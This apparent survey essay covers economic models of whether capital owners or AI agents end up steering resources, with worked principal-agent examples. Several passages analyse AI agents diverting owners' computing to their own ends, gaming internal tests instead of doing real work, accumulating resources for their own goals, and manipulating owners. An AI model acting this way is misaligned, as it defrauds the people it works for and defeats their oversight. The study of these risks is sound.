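# AI agents and the owners of capital: economic models of whose goals shape outcomes

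## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a software system that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out with little supervision. Firms now give such agents money to spend and computers to run on. The owners of those resources usually want profit. Training may have left the agents with a somewhat different goal, and competition between firms may reward a third. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of which goal determines how the resources are used, and the models give different answers.

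To illustrate the terms, suppose an investor owns a $100 million fund whose only holding is a company run by AI agents. The agents choose its products, buy its computing time, write its software and bargain with its suppliers. The investor's only standing instruction is to make the company grow and pay her an income. Developers have instructions this broad in mind. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes one from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, which tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Fifty years later, the investor's company is several times its original size. Its spending might then serve her goals, the agents' goals, or whatever goals helped companies and AI systems survive until then.

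### Principals, agents and the cost of delegation

Economists call the investor the principal, the party for whom someone else does the work. The agent does the work and chooses how to do it. The investor is also the capital owner, because she has legal title to the money, the company and the computers the AI agents run on, but a principal does not have to own anything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the same terms to a supervising AI that assigns subtasks to other AI systems. A company run by AI agents would probably have several layers of principals and agents.

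An agent is misaligned if its goal differs from its principal's, whether or not it acts on the difference. "Goal" here means what the system's choices tend to bring about, and does not imply that the system has feelings. AI systems may not have goals even in this limited sense. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as a textbook decision-maker would, but they also cite researchers who dispute whether the models have stable preferences.

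If the agents at the company favor whatever raises their score on an internal performance test, they may use computing time to pass the test instead of writing software that customers will buy. This is diversion, the use of the principal's resources for something the principal does not want. Pinter (2026) models a whole economy around such cases in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. The definition excludes honest failure, because an unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug is still work for the owner.

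How much a misaligned agent harms the investor depends partly on what she can see. A hidden action is a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe directly. If the investor could watch every use of the computing budget, she could reward useful work and penalise diversion. Usually she sees only results, and either diversion or a weak market can cause a bad quarter. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out in 1979 how an employer in this position should tie rewards to results, according to UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016).

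Hidden action and misalignment are different problems, though easy to confuse. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that between humans, differing goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. When both sides have the same information, a contract can in theory get an agent with quite different goals to do what the principal wants. An agent who shares the principal's goals can still do the wrong thing by accident, because each party lacks some of the other's information. LaCroix thinks AI differs in one respect, which is that a faulty objective can cause the problem on its own. Someone has to write down the system's objective, and nobody can do so completely.

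An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted for the work, and an agency loss is what the principal loses compared with having a perfectly faithful agent. The economist Robin Hanson distinguishes the two in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He argues that rents arise when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything an agent knows and does, but that a principal can get less than she wanted even from an agent that earns no rent. An AI system draws no salary, so it is not obvious what its rent would be. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, suggest computing time that the system obtains beyond the needs of the job and can use for its own purposes.

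One year at the company shows the difference between agency loss and agency rent. With perfectly faithful agents, the company would earn $7 million before computing costs of $1 million, leaving the investor $6 million. The actual agents use $2 million of computing, half of it for their own purposes. They also favour projects that score well on the internal test but sell badly, which cuts earnings before computing costs to $6.5 million. The investor pays $0.3 million for audits and is left with $4.2 million. The agency loss is therefore $1.8 million, of which $1 million is agency rent. The other $0.8 million consists of the $0.3 million spent on audits and the $0.5 million of earnings lost to poor products, neither of which goes to the agents as resources.

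Economists often divide such losses into three parts, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling proposed in 1976: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of its own good conduct ("bonding"), and the residual loss from their diverging interests (TheoryHub, *Agency costs*). Here monitoring accounts for $0.3 million and residual loss for $1.5 million, and the agents spend nothing on bonding.

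### Three meanings of "shaping outcomes"

The claim that somebody's goals shape outcomes can refer to who consumes the output, who holds the wealth, or what the resources are used for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the third meaning in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), an essay on wealth after the arrival of human-level AI. He says a set of values "controls" some resources when those resources serve those values, regardless of who legally owns them. In an ordinary firm with one owner, the three meanings roughly coincide, because the owner receives the dividend, holds the shares and decides what the firm is for.

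They need not coincide once agents can gain something for themselves. A version of the example with only the rent, and no audits or poor products, shows this. The fund earns 6% a year. The investor spends 2% of its value, the agents keep 1%, and the other 3% goes back into the fund. The agents consume nothing and reinvest what they keep, also at 6%. Their wealth therefore grows each year by 6% plus an amount equal to 1% of the investor's wealth. In millions of dollars, after *t* years the investor has 100 × 1.03^*t* and the agents have (100/3) × (1.06^*t* − 1.03^*t*).

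| Year | Investor's wealth ($m) | Agents' wealth ($m) | Investor's share of the total | Investor's yearly spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 25 | 209 | 73 | 74% | 4.2 |
| 50 | 438 | 468 | 48% | 8.8 |

By year 50 the investor (or her heirs) has more than four times as much wealth as at the start and spends more than four times as much. She does all the consuming in the example but holds less than half of the wealth. Delegating still left her better off than managing the fund herself, which would have given her $269 million if she had earned 4% and spent the same 2%. Perfectly faithful agents would have brought her $711 million.

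Christiano made this argument in general form in a reply that Carlier and Davidson print. He wrote that rents paid to AI systems can leave humans better off in absolute terms while reducing humanity's fraction of influence over the future. Carlier and Davidson were not sure why the fraction should matter if the total is growing, and guessed that it matters because resources are finite and influence is zero-sum. That seems right but incomplete. If the investor wants newly written software or more medical care, $438 million buys more than $100 million did. If she has to bid against the agents for land or electricity in fixed supply, her 48% share is a better guide to what she can get.

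Now suppose the law does not allow AI agents to own anything. The investor then has title to the entire $906 million, including the agents' $468 million, which sits in reserves and data centres on the company's books. If nothing else changes, slightly more than half of her wealth serves purposes that are not hers. Christiano (2019) draws the same contrast between wealth on paper and effective control over resources in *What failure looks like*. He imagines investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable corporations while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they are having an effect on the world.

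Two of the formal models show that people could, in theory, own capital without consuming anything, or consume without having control. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity. When buyers cannot tell perfectly how a machine will behave, the only stable outcome is that machines produce nothing except more machines, and the owners consume nothing. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) instead removes human control altogether. AI agents grow barley and hops, trade with one another to make beer, and decide how much of it to send to humans, who may still receive a good deal. In the simplest version, written principles require each agent to pass on at least half. A result about ownership, control or consumption therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other two.

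### Four assumptions on which the models differ

The figures in the table depend on conditions that another modeller might well reject: the agents had a goal of their own, the investor could not stop them from taking 1%, the agents could save what they took, and no rival offered to do the work for less. Most of the disagreement between the models is over four questions of this sort.

1. Can anyone choose the agent's goal? Christiano supposed in 2014 that owners would probably, in time, determine the values of their machines directly. Hadfield and Koh compare the design of a training objective to the drafting of a contract, which never covers every contingency, and conclude that we cannot be sure what today's agents are optimising. Pinter takes the agent's goal as given. In Chassang's model humans write the agents' first principles, which then mutate.

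2. What can the owner observe? Transparency is the accuracy with which owners or buyers can tell what an AI system will do. Ely and Szentes reach opposite conclusions for perfect transparency and for transparency that falls even slightly short of it. Observation may also be of little use without enforcement: the owner in Pinter's model knows the agent's goal and foresees its choices, and still cannot dictate how it uses the computers.

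3. Can the agent keep and reinvest what it gains? If the investor's agents used up their 1% every year, she would still have $438 million in year 50, and it would be all the wealth there was. Hanson notes that whether AI systems could save and accumulate capital depends on the market and on property arrangements. A system that somebody switches off after each task has little means of carrying a rent forward, as Carlier and Davidson observe. Legal property is not the only route, however. The machines in Ely and Szentes's economy hold no savings, and their gains take the form of further machines like themselves.

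4. Who competes with whom? Agents that bid against one another for the investor's business should push rents down, and since AI systems are easy to copy there could be many bidders. Competition over growth works differently, because it favours whichever company or AI system expands fastest, regardless of whom the expansion benefits. Agents may also coordinate with one another, which Hanson lists among the things that make agents harder to manage.

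### The main positions

Each of the following positions combines particular answers to those questions with a claim about the result.

- Owners' goals persist: once machines replace human labour and owners can set the machines' values, whoever holds a given share of the world's capital may keep that share for a very long time (Christiano's view in 2014, which he called plausible but far from certain).
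- Agency problems stay in proportion: Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, and finds no support in the economics of agency for the idea that smarter agents are, other things equal, worse ones.
- AI systems accumulate influence of their own: rents of an ordinary size, saved for long enough, could give them more say over the future than humans have, on the account that Carlier and Davidson give of Christiano's later view.
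- Owners keep the title and lose the decisions: Christiano argued in 2019 that measured profits could go on rising while human intentions had less and less effect on what corporations and governments do.
- Selection favours self-reproduction: short of perfect transparency, according to Ely and Szentes, markets cannot stop the spread of machines that put output into more machines.
- Agents can police one another: Chassang finds that a population of AI agents may go on serving humans if its members refuse to trade with agents that do not, provided that they relax the rule whenever they are not a large enough majority.
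- Prices restrain diversion: in Pinter's model, useful computing becomes more valuable at the margin as agents divert more of it, which discourages further diversion, although the risk of a loss common to all firms weakens the effect.

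## The case that capital owners' goals persist

Christiano's 2014 essay starts from a model of wealth that he called naive and empirically untenable. In it, people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls resources also controls what is made from them. The model divides control among sets of values, which can be as broad as utilitarianism or as narrow as one politician's self-interest. Some values favour spending now, and others favour investing to control more later. If everyone invested everything, total resources would grow and each set of values would keep its initial share for ever. If some people spend, the shares held by their values shrink until the most patient values control nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing.

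Christiano wrote no equations, but the model needs only two. Let *w*ᵢ(*t*) be the wealth that serves values *i* in period *t*, *r* the return on wealth, and *s*ᵢ the fraction of income that those values save. Then

*w*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 + *s*ᵢ*r*) × *w*ᵢ(*t*)

and their share of all wealth, *x*ᵢ, follows

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) × (1 + *s*ᵢ*r*) / (1 + *Sr*)

where *S* is the average saving rate, weighted by wealth. A share rises if its owner saves more than *S* and falls if she saves less.

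Suppose the return on wealth is 10% a period. One owner starts with 1% of the world's wealth and saves 90% of her income, so her wealth grows by 9% a period. Everyone else saves 50%, so their wealth grows by 5%. The ratio of her wealth to theirs starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.09/1.05 each period, so she has as much wealth as everyone else combined after ln 99 / ln(1.09/1.05), or about 123 periods.

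| Period | Share of the owner who saves 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 123 | 50% |
| 200 | 95% |

By period 123 the others' wealth has grown about 400-fold, but they own half of the world, down from 99%.

### Why the model fails for people and might hold for machines

History has been very different. Christiano thought this was mostly because people are the most important resource in the world, and someone who controls a share of the world today cannot control the same share of tomorrow's people. He saw four such obstacles and thought that machine intelligence could remove each of them.

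Children do not reliably take on their parents' values. If 1% of this generation holds some set of values, the fraction in the next generation may be quite different, and over time society seems to approach an equilibrium that depends little on any one generation's decisions. Christiano expected owners to be able to set machines' values, which would avoid this problem. If 1% of today's machine intelligences served a given set of values, they could ensure that 1% of the new ones did too.

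Wages are a second reason an owner's share of the world's capital can shrink. Someone with 1% of that capital collects only about 0.3% of world product, because most of world product goes to workers. If the world saves 10% of its income, she has to save 0.1% of world product, a third of everything she earns, to keep her 1% share. Once machines do the work, she also collects 1% of what used to be wages, and can keep her share by saving at the average rate.

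Governments tax large fortunes and sometimes confiscate them, but Christiano thought machines that argue as persuasively as humans might well win political representation. If 1% of them share an owner's values, he saw no particular reason to expect politics to work against those values. Owners also die, and the managers who take over never quite share their aims. A machine manager could be designed to share the owner's aims exactly, and it or its copies might then serve indefinitely.

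The four answers give the case less support than their number suggests. The answers about heirs and managers both assume that owners can give machines the goals they want, which experiments on present AI systems have only begun to test. The answer about taxes assumes that machines get votes and that those votes are divided among values in roughly the same proportions as capital. If only humans vote, most voters will own little capital and have a strong reason to tax it. Of the four answers, economists have examined the one about wages most closely.

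### Losses change shares only when rivals escape them

Christiano thought that losses to accident, theft and bad luck would not wear down an owner's share of the world's resources. If nobody gets what she loses, the loss only lowers the growth rate. A world that grows by 2% a year while 1% of everything is destroyed has a net growth rate of 1%. If somebody does get it, then picking up other people's losses is profitable, and an owner with *x*% of the world's resources can own *x*% of that activity too.

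Imperfect copying of goals is a harder case. Suppose that with each generation of machines, 99% of an owner's resources keep serving her goal and 1% go to another use. After 100 generations, 0.99^100, or about 37%, still serve it. How her share changes depends on everyone else. In the equations, the growth factor becomes *k*ᵢ(1 + *s*ᵢ*r*), where *k*ᵢ is the fraction kept.

If an owner loses 1% while her rivals copy their goals perfectly, and she saves 50% as they do, her share of the world falls from 1% to about 0.37%. She could keep her share constant by saving 61%. An owner who saves 90% still overtakes the rest, but needs 168 periods instead of 123. If the rivals also lose 1%, and nobody benefits from the losses, the factor 0.99 cancels out of every comparison and she again needs 123 periods.

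In the third case, the one that should worry owners, every owner loses 1% of her resources per generation to goals that no owner holds, and the lost resources grow as fast as the rest. The owners then keep their positions relative to one another, but their combined share falls to 37% of the total. Christiano's reply about windfalls does not help here, because an owner cannot buy a stake in the winners if they are her own machines, accumulating resources for their own goals.

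Christiano wrote that the arrival of machine intelligence might fix the distribution of influence for a very long time, but he warned that it might first shift influence, perhaps largely toward machines with alien values. This shift would not require a catastrophe. Borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction, he said that the world might end in a "whimper" rather than a "bang". The equations preserve the goals of whoever holds the capital when the process starts, whether human or machine.

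### Whether full automation sends nearly all income to capital

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements on balance, much as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, its return then falls faster than its quantity rises, and workers gain. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises as it accumulates.

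If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is constant and the capital share starts at 30%, doubling the capital per worker cuts the share to 18% at an elasticity of 0.5 and raises it to 38% at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase raises it to 81%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that substitutability has been low in the past, at least in the United States. They expect the elasticity to exceed 1 once every good has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a fairly close substitute. The capital share would then approach 100% as capital accumulates.

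Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, reach a more conditional answer. Their economy consists of many tasks that are complements, with an elasticity σ below 1 between them. Each year machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks that humans still do, so that in the limit they do everything. Wages then grow at the rate

(growth of capital − growth of hours worked − θ) / σ

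More capital raises wages by making the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck, while automation lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, hours worked are constant and capital grows by 4% a year. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks by 1% a year (θ), wages grow by 6%, faster than capital, and labour's share of income rises. If θ is 3%, wages grow by only 2% and labour's share falls.

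In the full model people also choose how much to save and work, and capital takes over the economy if

θ > (1 − σ)(*A* − δ − ρ)

Here *A* is output per unit of capital when machines do everything, δ is the depreciation rate for owners, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. In this model, faster accumulation makes a takeover by capital less likely, the opposite of what Piketty feared. From data for 1970 to 2019, Bond and Kremens infer that θ is about 0.9% a year. Dividing by 1 − σ gives 1.72%, which is below their threshold of at least 4.79%, so they conclude that automation is too slow for capital to take over.

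I would not lean on that conclusion, but the threshold is informative.

If σ is 0.5, machines would have to take over at least 2.4% of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve them in 29 years. At the pace inferred from the data, halving them would take about 80 years. But most of the data predate AI agents, and the answer would reverse if the pace tripled.

Labour's share of income can vanish even if some sectors always remain to be automated, according to *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021). If technology meets a condition that makes robots ever cheaper relative to human labour, workers can keep moving to sectors where humans still have an advantage. But if people's spending patterns eventually stop changing as they grow richer, those sectors never attract enough demand, and labour's share vanishes.

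In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) distinguishes a capital share that rises from one that goes to 100%, and thinks labour's share would go to zero only under very specific conditions. Either labour and capital must be perfect substitutes, so that humans have no comparative advantage in anything, or capital must grow without bound. Unbounded growth requires the return on one more machine to exceed depreciation plus savers' impatience, however many machines already exist. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models come out, so with impatience at 3%, capital would have to return more than 33% a year for ever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

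Two things weaken this criticism. Albrecht holds technology fixed apart from the elasticity, while in Bond and Kremens's model continuing automation can push the capital share to 100% even though tasks remain complements. Also, the progress that makes old machines obsolete makes new ones cheaper or better, so each dollar of saving buys more. The two sides still disagree about how quickly capital can reproduce itself, and therefore whether it can clear Albrecht's 33% hurdle. Before depreciation, a robot factory that builds its own equivalent in one year returns 100%, well above the hurdle, while one that takes five years returns 20%, which is below it.

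Christiano's argument holds even if Albrecht is partly right. To keep a constant share of the world's capital, an owner without wages must save at the average rate divided by capital's share of income. That is 3.3 times the average rate when capital's share of income is 30%, but only 1.25 times when it is 80%.

### Taxes and seizure

A tax at the same rate on all capital income slows everyone's accumulation, but owners who save the same fraction of their after-tax income keep the same shares relative to one another. A heavier tax on some owners slows their growth relative to the others'. In the example with a 10% return, a 44% tax on the income of the owner who saves 90%, with no tax on the others, would cut her growth to their 5% and keep her share of the world's capital at 1%.

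Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive and global tax on capital for this reason. They think full automation makes redistribution easier in one way, because governments no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But full automation also makes capital harder to tax. At a 5% return, an owner who sends all new investment to a low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country. At a 100% return, it takes a year at most. A country that attracts most of the world's new capital might soon outgrow all the countries that want to punish it.

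Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers as long as labour still matters. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they respond by building less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. International agreement does not prevent this, because owners can still avoid the tax by consuming instead of saving.

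Bond and Kremens also find that taxing capital slows growth, but they compare the tax with slowing automation. With σ = 0.5 and the other values they consider reasonable, their formulas give growth of about 2.4% a year without intervention. If a government guaranteed workers 20% of national income, growth would fall to about 1.3% with the tax and 0.4% with slower automation.

Owners also risk having their wealth seized outright, and this risk accumulates over a long horizon. An owner who faces a 1% chance each year of losing everything has only a 29% chance of getting through the 123 years she needs to catch up with her rivals. Trammell and Patel note that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. That would protect property from a popular uprising, but whoever commands the army could still seize it.

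### Which owners prevail

When returns are uncertain, owners differ in what they bet on as well as in how much they save. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which traders survive in complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible future event. Survival depends entirely on traders' beliefs and their discount factors (the weight each trader gives to the next period relative to the present one).

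Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work this out for events that recur with fixed probabilities. A trader's survival index is

ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where β is the discount factor, *p* the true probability of each event and *q* the probability that the trader assigns to it. The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs and is zero if they are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, in the sense that their consumption goes to zero.

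Suppose the event is a fair coin toss. One owner knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.94. Another believes that heads comes up 60% of the time but has a discount factor of 0.97. The second owner's error lowers their index by 0.020, to −0.051, but the accurate owner's index is lower still, at −0.062, so the accurate owner's share of wealth shrinks toward zero. In Christiano's terms, the second owner's greater patience outweighed their lack of knowledge, and the result did not depend on what either owner wanted the money for.

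Several conditions limit the result. Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total resources are bounded, and warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly, as they are meant to in Christiano's world. Wealth shares also need not settle down: if two owners have equal indices but different beliefs, luck moves wealth back and forth between them, and each will at times hold almost everything. In incomplete markets, where some risks have no corresponding claim to trade, the owner whom the result predicts will lose can come to dominate. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an excessive optimist does so by saving too much. Coury finds that incomplete markets let a range of beliefs survive whatever the discount factors, including some that never converge on the truth.

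Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to remove most differences in investing skill, at least among people who can spend the same amount on advice. Attitudes to risk would still matter. Among owners who save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, almost certainly end up with nearly everything. For example, a gamble might gain 60% or lose 50% with equal probability. Its average return is 5%, but an owner who stakes her whole fortune every round typically loses about 11% a round, because a win and a loss together leave her with 80% of what she had. If she stakes a sixth of her fortune each time, it typically grows by about 0.4% a round.

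The world would then belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Starting wealth is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded stock that households own, and that private firms, which most people cannot invest in, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. The goals that persist may therefore be those of a minority of owners.

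### Why surviving firms need not serve their owners

Firms hold most capital, and a firm may survive without doing what its investors want. Economists used to dismiss this possibility by citing an argument, associated with Milton Friedman, that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profit.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, confirm a version of the argument for firms that can invest only what they have earned. Survival then depends on the owner's discount factor multiplied by the firm's return, so a profit maximiser drives out a consistently less profitable rival whose owner is equally patient. A more patient owner can survive with a less profitable firm, since a discount factor of 0.97 and a gross return of 1.06 give a slightly higher product than 0.94 and 1.09. The argument may fail once investors can put money into other people's firms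 and disagree about which are profitable, because mistaken investors can grow richer and keep bad firms going. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, adds another exception, a firm with market power that sacrifices some profit to hurt its competitors more than itself.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, show that a firm that maximises profit in their model is certain to fail in finite time. The firm has random earnings and goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Its profit is the expected present value of what it pays out. Retaining capital reduces current payouts and brings diminishing returns, so once capital reaches a certain level, the firm maximises profit by paying out any excess. Its reserve therefore never exceeds that level, and a run of losses eventually uses it up.

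A firm that pays out less can last for ever. If earnings average *m* a year with variance *v*, the firm pays out a constant *d* that is less than *m*, and it starts with capital *y*, the probability that it never fails is

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *d*)*y*/*v*]

If *m* is 10, *d* is 8 and *v* is 100, with money measured in millions of dollars, a firm that starts with $20 million has a 55% chance of surviving forever, and one that starts with $100 million has a 98% chance.

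Investors will still finance firms that don't maximise profits if those firms are productive enough to match the returns available elsewhere. Suppose a firm could generate payouts worth $1.50 for each dollar invested, and investors can get only $1.20 elsewhere. The firm can pay them 80% of what a profit maximiser would, or $1.20, and keep the rest as a reserve. If every new cohort includes some firms that do this, eventually almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers.

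Dutta and Radner name one exception that matters for AI. Selection does favour profit maximisers when starting a firm involves unrecoverable costs and others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Any delay in copying restores the original result. AI workers are easy to copy, but the computers, power supplies and customers that a firm needs are not, so some delay is likely. Faster copying would still narrow productivity gaps and leave managers with less to hold back.

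When a profit-maximising firm fails, its owner has already received payouts that she can invest in another firm, so her wealth may survive any number of bankruptcies. The firms that last for ever are those that withhold part of their earnings from her. In the example with average earnings of $10 million and payouts of $8 million, a surviving firm's reserves grow by about $2 million a year on average. She may legally own all of these reserves while the managers, human or AI, decide whether she ever receives them.

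## The case that agency theory limits what AI agents can take

For half a century, economists have studied how much a manager can keep from an owner, and Robin Hanson thinks their results are reassuring about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to Christiano's 2019 essay, in which automated firms and governments gradually stop serving human intentions. Hanson took Christiano to mean that more capable AI systems would collect rents and cause losses so large that people would be worse off for having them.

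### Hanson's argument

Hanson finds it plausible that when people do twice as much of something and get twice the value from it, they also lose about twice as much to imperfect agents, and the agents' rents double too. With perfectly faithful agents, the investor in the $100 million company would have earned $6 million in a year. She earned $4.2 million, a loss of $1.8 million. If abler agents double both the potential earnings and the loss, she earns $8.4 million. For her to earn less than the original $4.2 million, the loss would have to rise to more than $7.8 million, over four times as much, while the potential earnings only doubled.

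Hanson knew of no work on agency that predicts this. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions and information are hidden, when results are a noisy guide to effort, when either side is impatient or averse to risk, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things equal. Their models usually assume an agent that reasons correctly in every situation, yet Hanson says the rents and losses in these models are typically modest.

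Hanson also offered the analogy of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspected that the child does better on average with a smarter minister, and also when all the candidates become smarter. Christiano answered that the child does worse when the king next door gets smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to their own advisers to keep up. Hanson wanted to see a model in which better advisers harm both kingdoms.

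Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent" when Hanson wrote. He accepted that something special about AI might justify Christiano's fears, but thought the burden of argument was on anyone who says AI is radically different from the cases in those papers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he recalled being baffled when Christiano denied that his scenario was about unusually bad agency problems. Hanson said that if the worry was a redistribution of wealth, any large social change could cause one.

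Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on AI risk. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, and expected human-level AI to take at least another century. Companies now use AI agents whose terms of work and failures anyone can study, so some of the details he wanted to wait for are available. This weakens his argument about timing but not his argument about rents, which doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

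### Where an agent's rent comes from

The simplest model of hidden action shows what the size of a rent depends on. An owner gives an agent a job that can succeed or fail. If the agent works, it bears a cost *c* and the job succeeds with probability p_H. If it shirks, it bears no cost and the job succeeds with a lower probability p_L. The owner sees only the result. Both care about their average payoff, not risk, and the agent could earn nothing elsewhere. The agent also has limited liability, which here means the owner can withhold pay after a failure but cannot make the agent pay her.

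Any payment for failure would only make shirking more attractive, so the owner pays *w* for success and nothing otherwise. The agent works if

p_H × *w* − *c* ≥ p_L × *w*

The smallest payment that achieves this is

*w* = *c* / (p_H − p_L)

On average the agent then receives p_H × *w* and bears the cost *c*, which leaves it a rent of

p_L × *c* / (p_H − p_L)

Suppose that work costs the agent 10 and succeeds 80% of the time, while shirking succeeds 40% of the time. The owner has to promise 25 for success. The agent then receives 20 on average, so its rent is 10. If shirking succeeds 60% of the time, the payment rises to 50 and the rent to 30. An owner who could see the work being done would pay 10 in both cases, and the agent would earn no rent.

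| Chance of success when shirking | Payment for success | Agent's rent | Value of success above which the owner pays for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 200 |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 3,200 |

The last column shows why rents can understate the owner's loss. Suppose success is worth 40 to the owner and shirking succeeds 40% of the time. With a faithful agent, she would get 0.8 × 40 − 10, or 22. If she offers 25 for success, she keeps 0.8 × 15, or 12. She does better to offer nothing and let the agent shirk, which gives her 0.4 × 40, or 16. The agent earns no rent, but she still gets 6 less than she would with a faithful agent, because the agent doesn't do work that was worth doing.

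In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's review of this literature, Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should lead to rents at all. He had seen a standard model with hidden effort and no rent, and he expected competition between agents to eliminate any rents. He thought "monopoly rent" might be a better name if rents survive only where competition is weak. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had overstated the point, and revised a sentence to say that AI agents could earn rents instead of that agents will.

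Limited liability explains the difference. Suppose the agent has to buy the job for an upfront fee of 10. The agent loses the fee whether it works or shirks, so the fee doesn't change the incentive to work created by the promise of 25, but it reduces the agent's average gain to zero. When shirking succeeds 60% of the time, a fee of 30 reduces the gain to zero. If the agent is indifferent to risk, hidden effort therefore produces a rent or a loss only when the agent can neither pay in advance nor forfeit something afterwards. The textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* makes the same point. Competition between agents does not remove the rent if they have nothing to bid with. A rival that offered to do the job for 20 instead of 25 would gain 6 by working and 8 by shirking, so it would shirk, and the owner should turn it down.

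Losses in models of this kind can be large even when agents are perfectly rational. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa compare the total value that the owner and agent could produce with the value they produce under the contract that is best for the owner. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels open to the agent, so up to half of the value can be lost with two levels and up to nine tenths with ten. Typical losses may be far smaller, but an AI agent that runs a company has many more than ten ways to direct its effort.

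### What could serve as payment for an AI

Carlier and Davidson thought that replacing the wage in the model with computing time would make little difference. If a job uses 10 hours of computing that the agent would rather spend on its own projects, the owner could promise it 25 free hours for success, and the agent would have a net gain of 10 hours on average.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes incentives for personal assistants that serve the same user for weeks. These are how long the agent keeps its job, how much of its memory it keeps and the reputation it builds. The paper treats the strength of an agent's response to these incentives as something to measure. If an agent does not respond at all, the formula for the rent does not apply, and the owner has to rely on training or supervision.

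An AI system without property is an extreme case of limited liability. It cannot pay a fee, and all it can lose is its computing time, its memory and its continued operation. If the agent would rather give up 10 than be shut down, the threat of shutdown after a failure could replace the fee. But in the example, an agent that works hard still fails 20% of the time, and the owner would have to shut it down after each failure.

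The agent in the economic sense is often the company that supplies the AI. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token (a few characters of text) or by subscription. They suggest paying for results such as profit or audience engagement instead. A large company can post a bond or accept a penalty, so limited liability matters less. Any remaining rent goes to the company's shareholders, which changes how wealth is divided among humans but gives none of it to AI systems.

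### When abler agents take more

With the two probabilities fixed, the rent is a constant multiple of the cost of the work, so jobs ten times as large bring rents ten times as large, which is the proportional growth Hanson expects. Some improvements in ability reduce the rent. If a more capable agent succeeds 95% of the time when it works and still 40% when it shirks, the payment falls from 25 to 18.2 and the rent from 10 to 7.3. The rent also falls when the work costs less.

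The effect reverses when greater ability raises the chance of success without work. "Success" in the model means whatever triggers the payment, so an agent may succeed by passing the owner's tests without doing what she wanted. If its chance of passing this way rises from 40% to 75%, the rent rises from 10 to 150, although the work still costs 10. Smarter agents could therefore earn less or more, depending on whether their ability to do the job improves faster than their ability to fake it.

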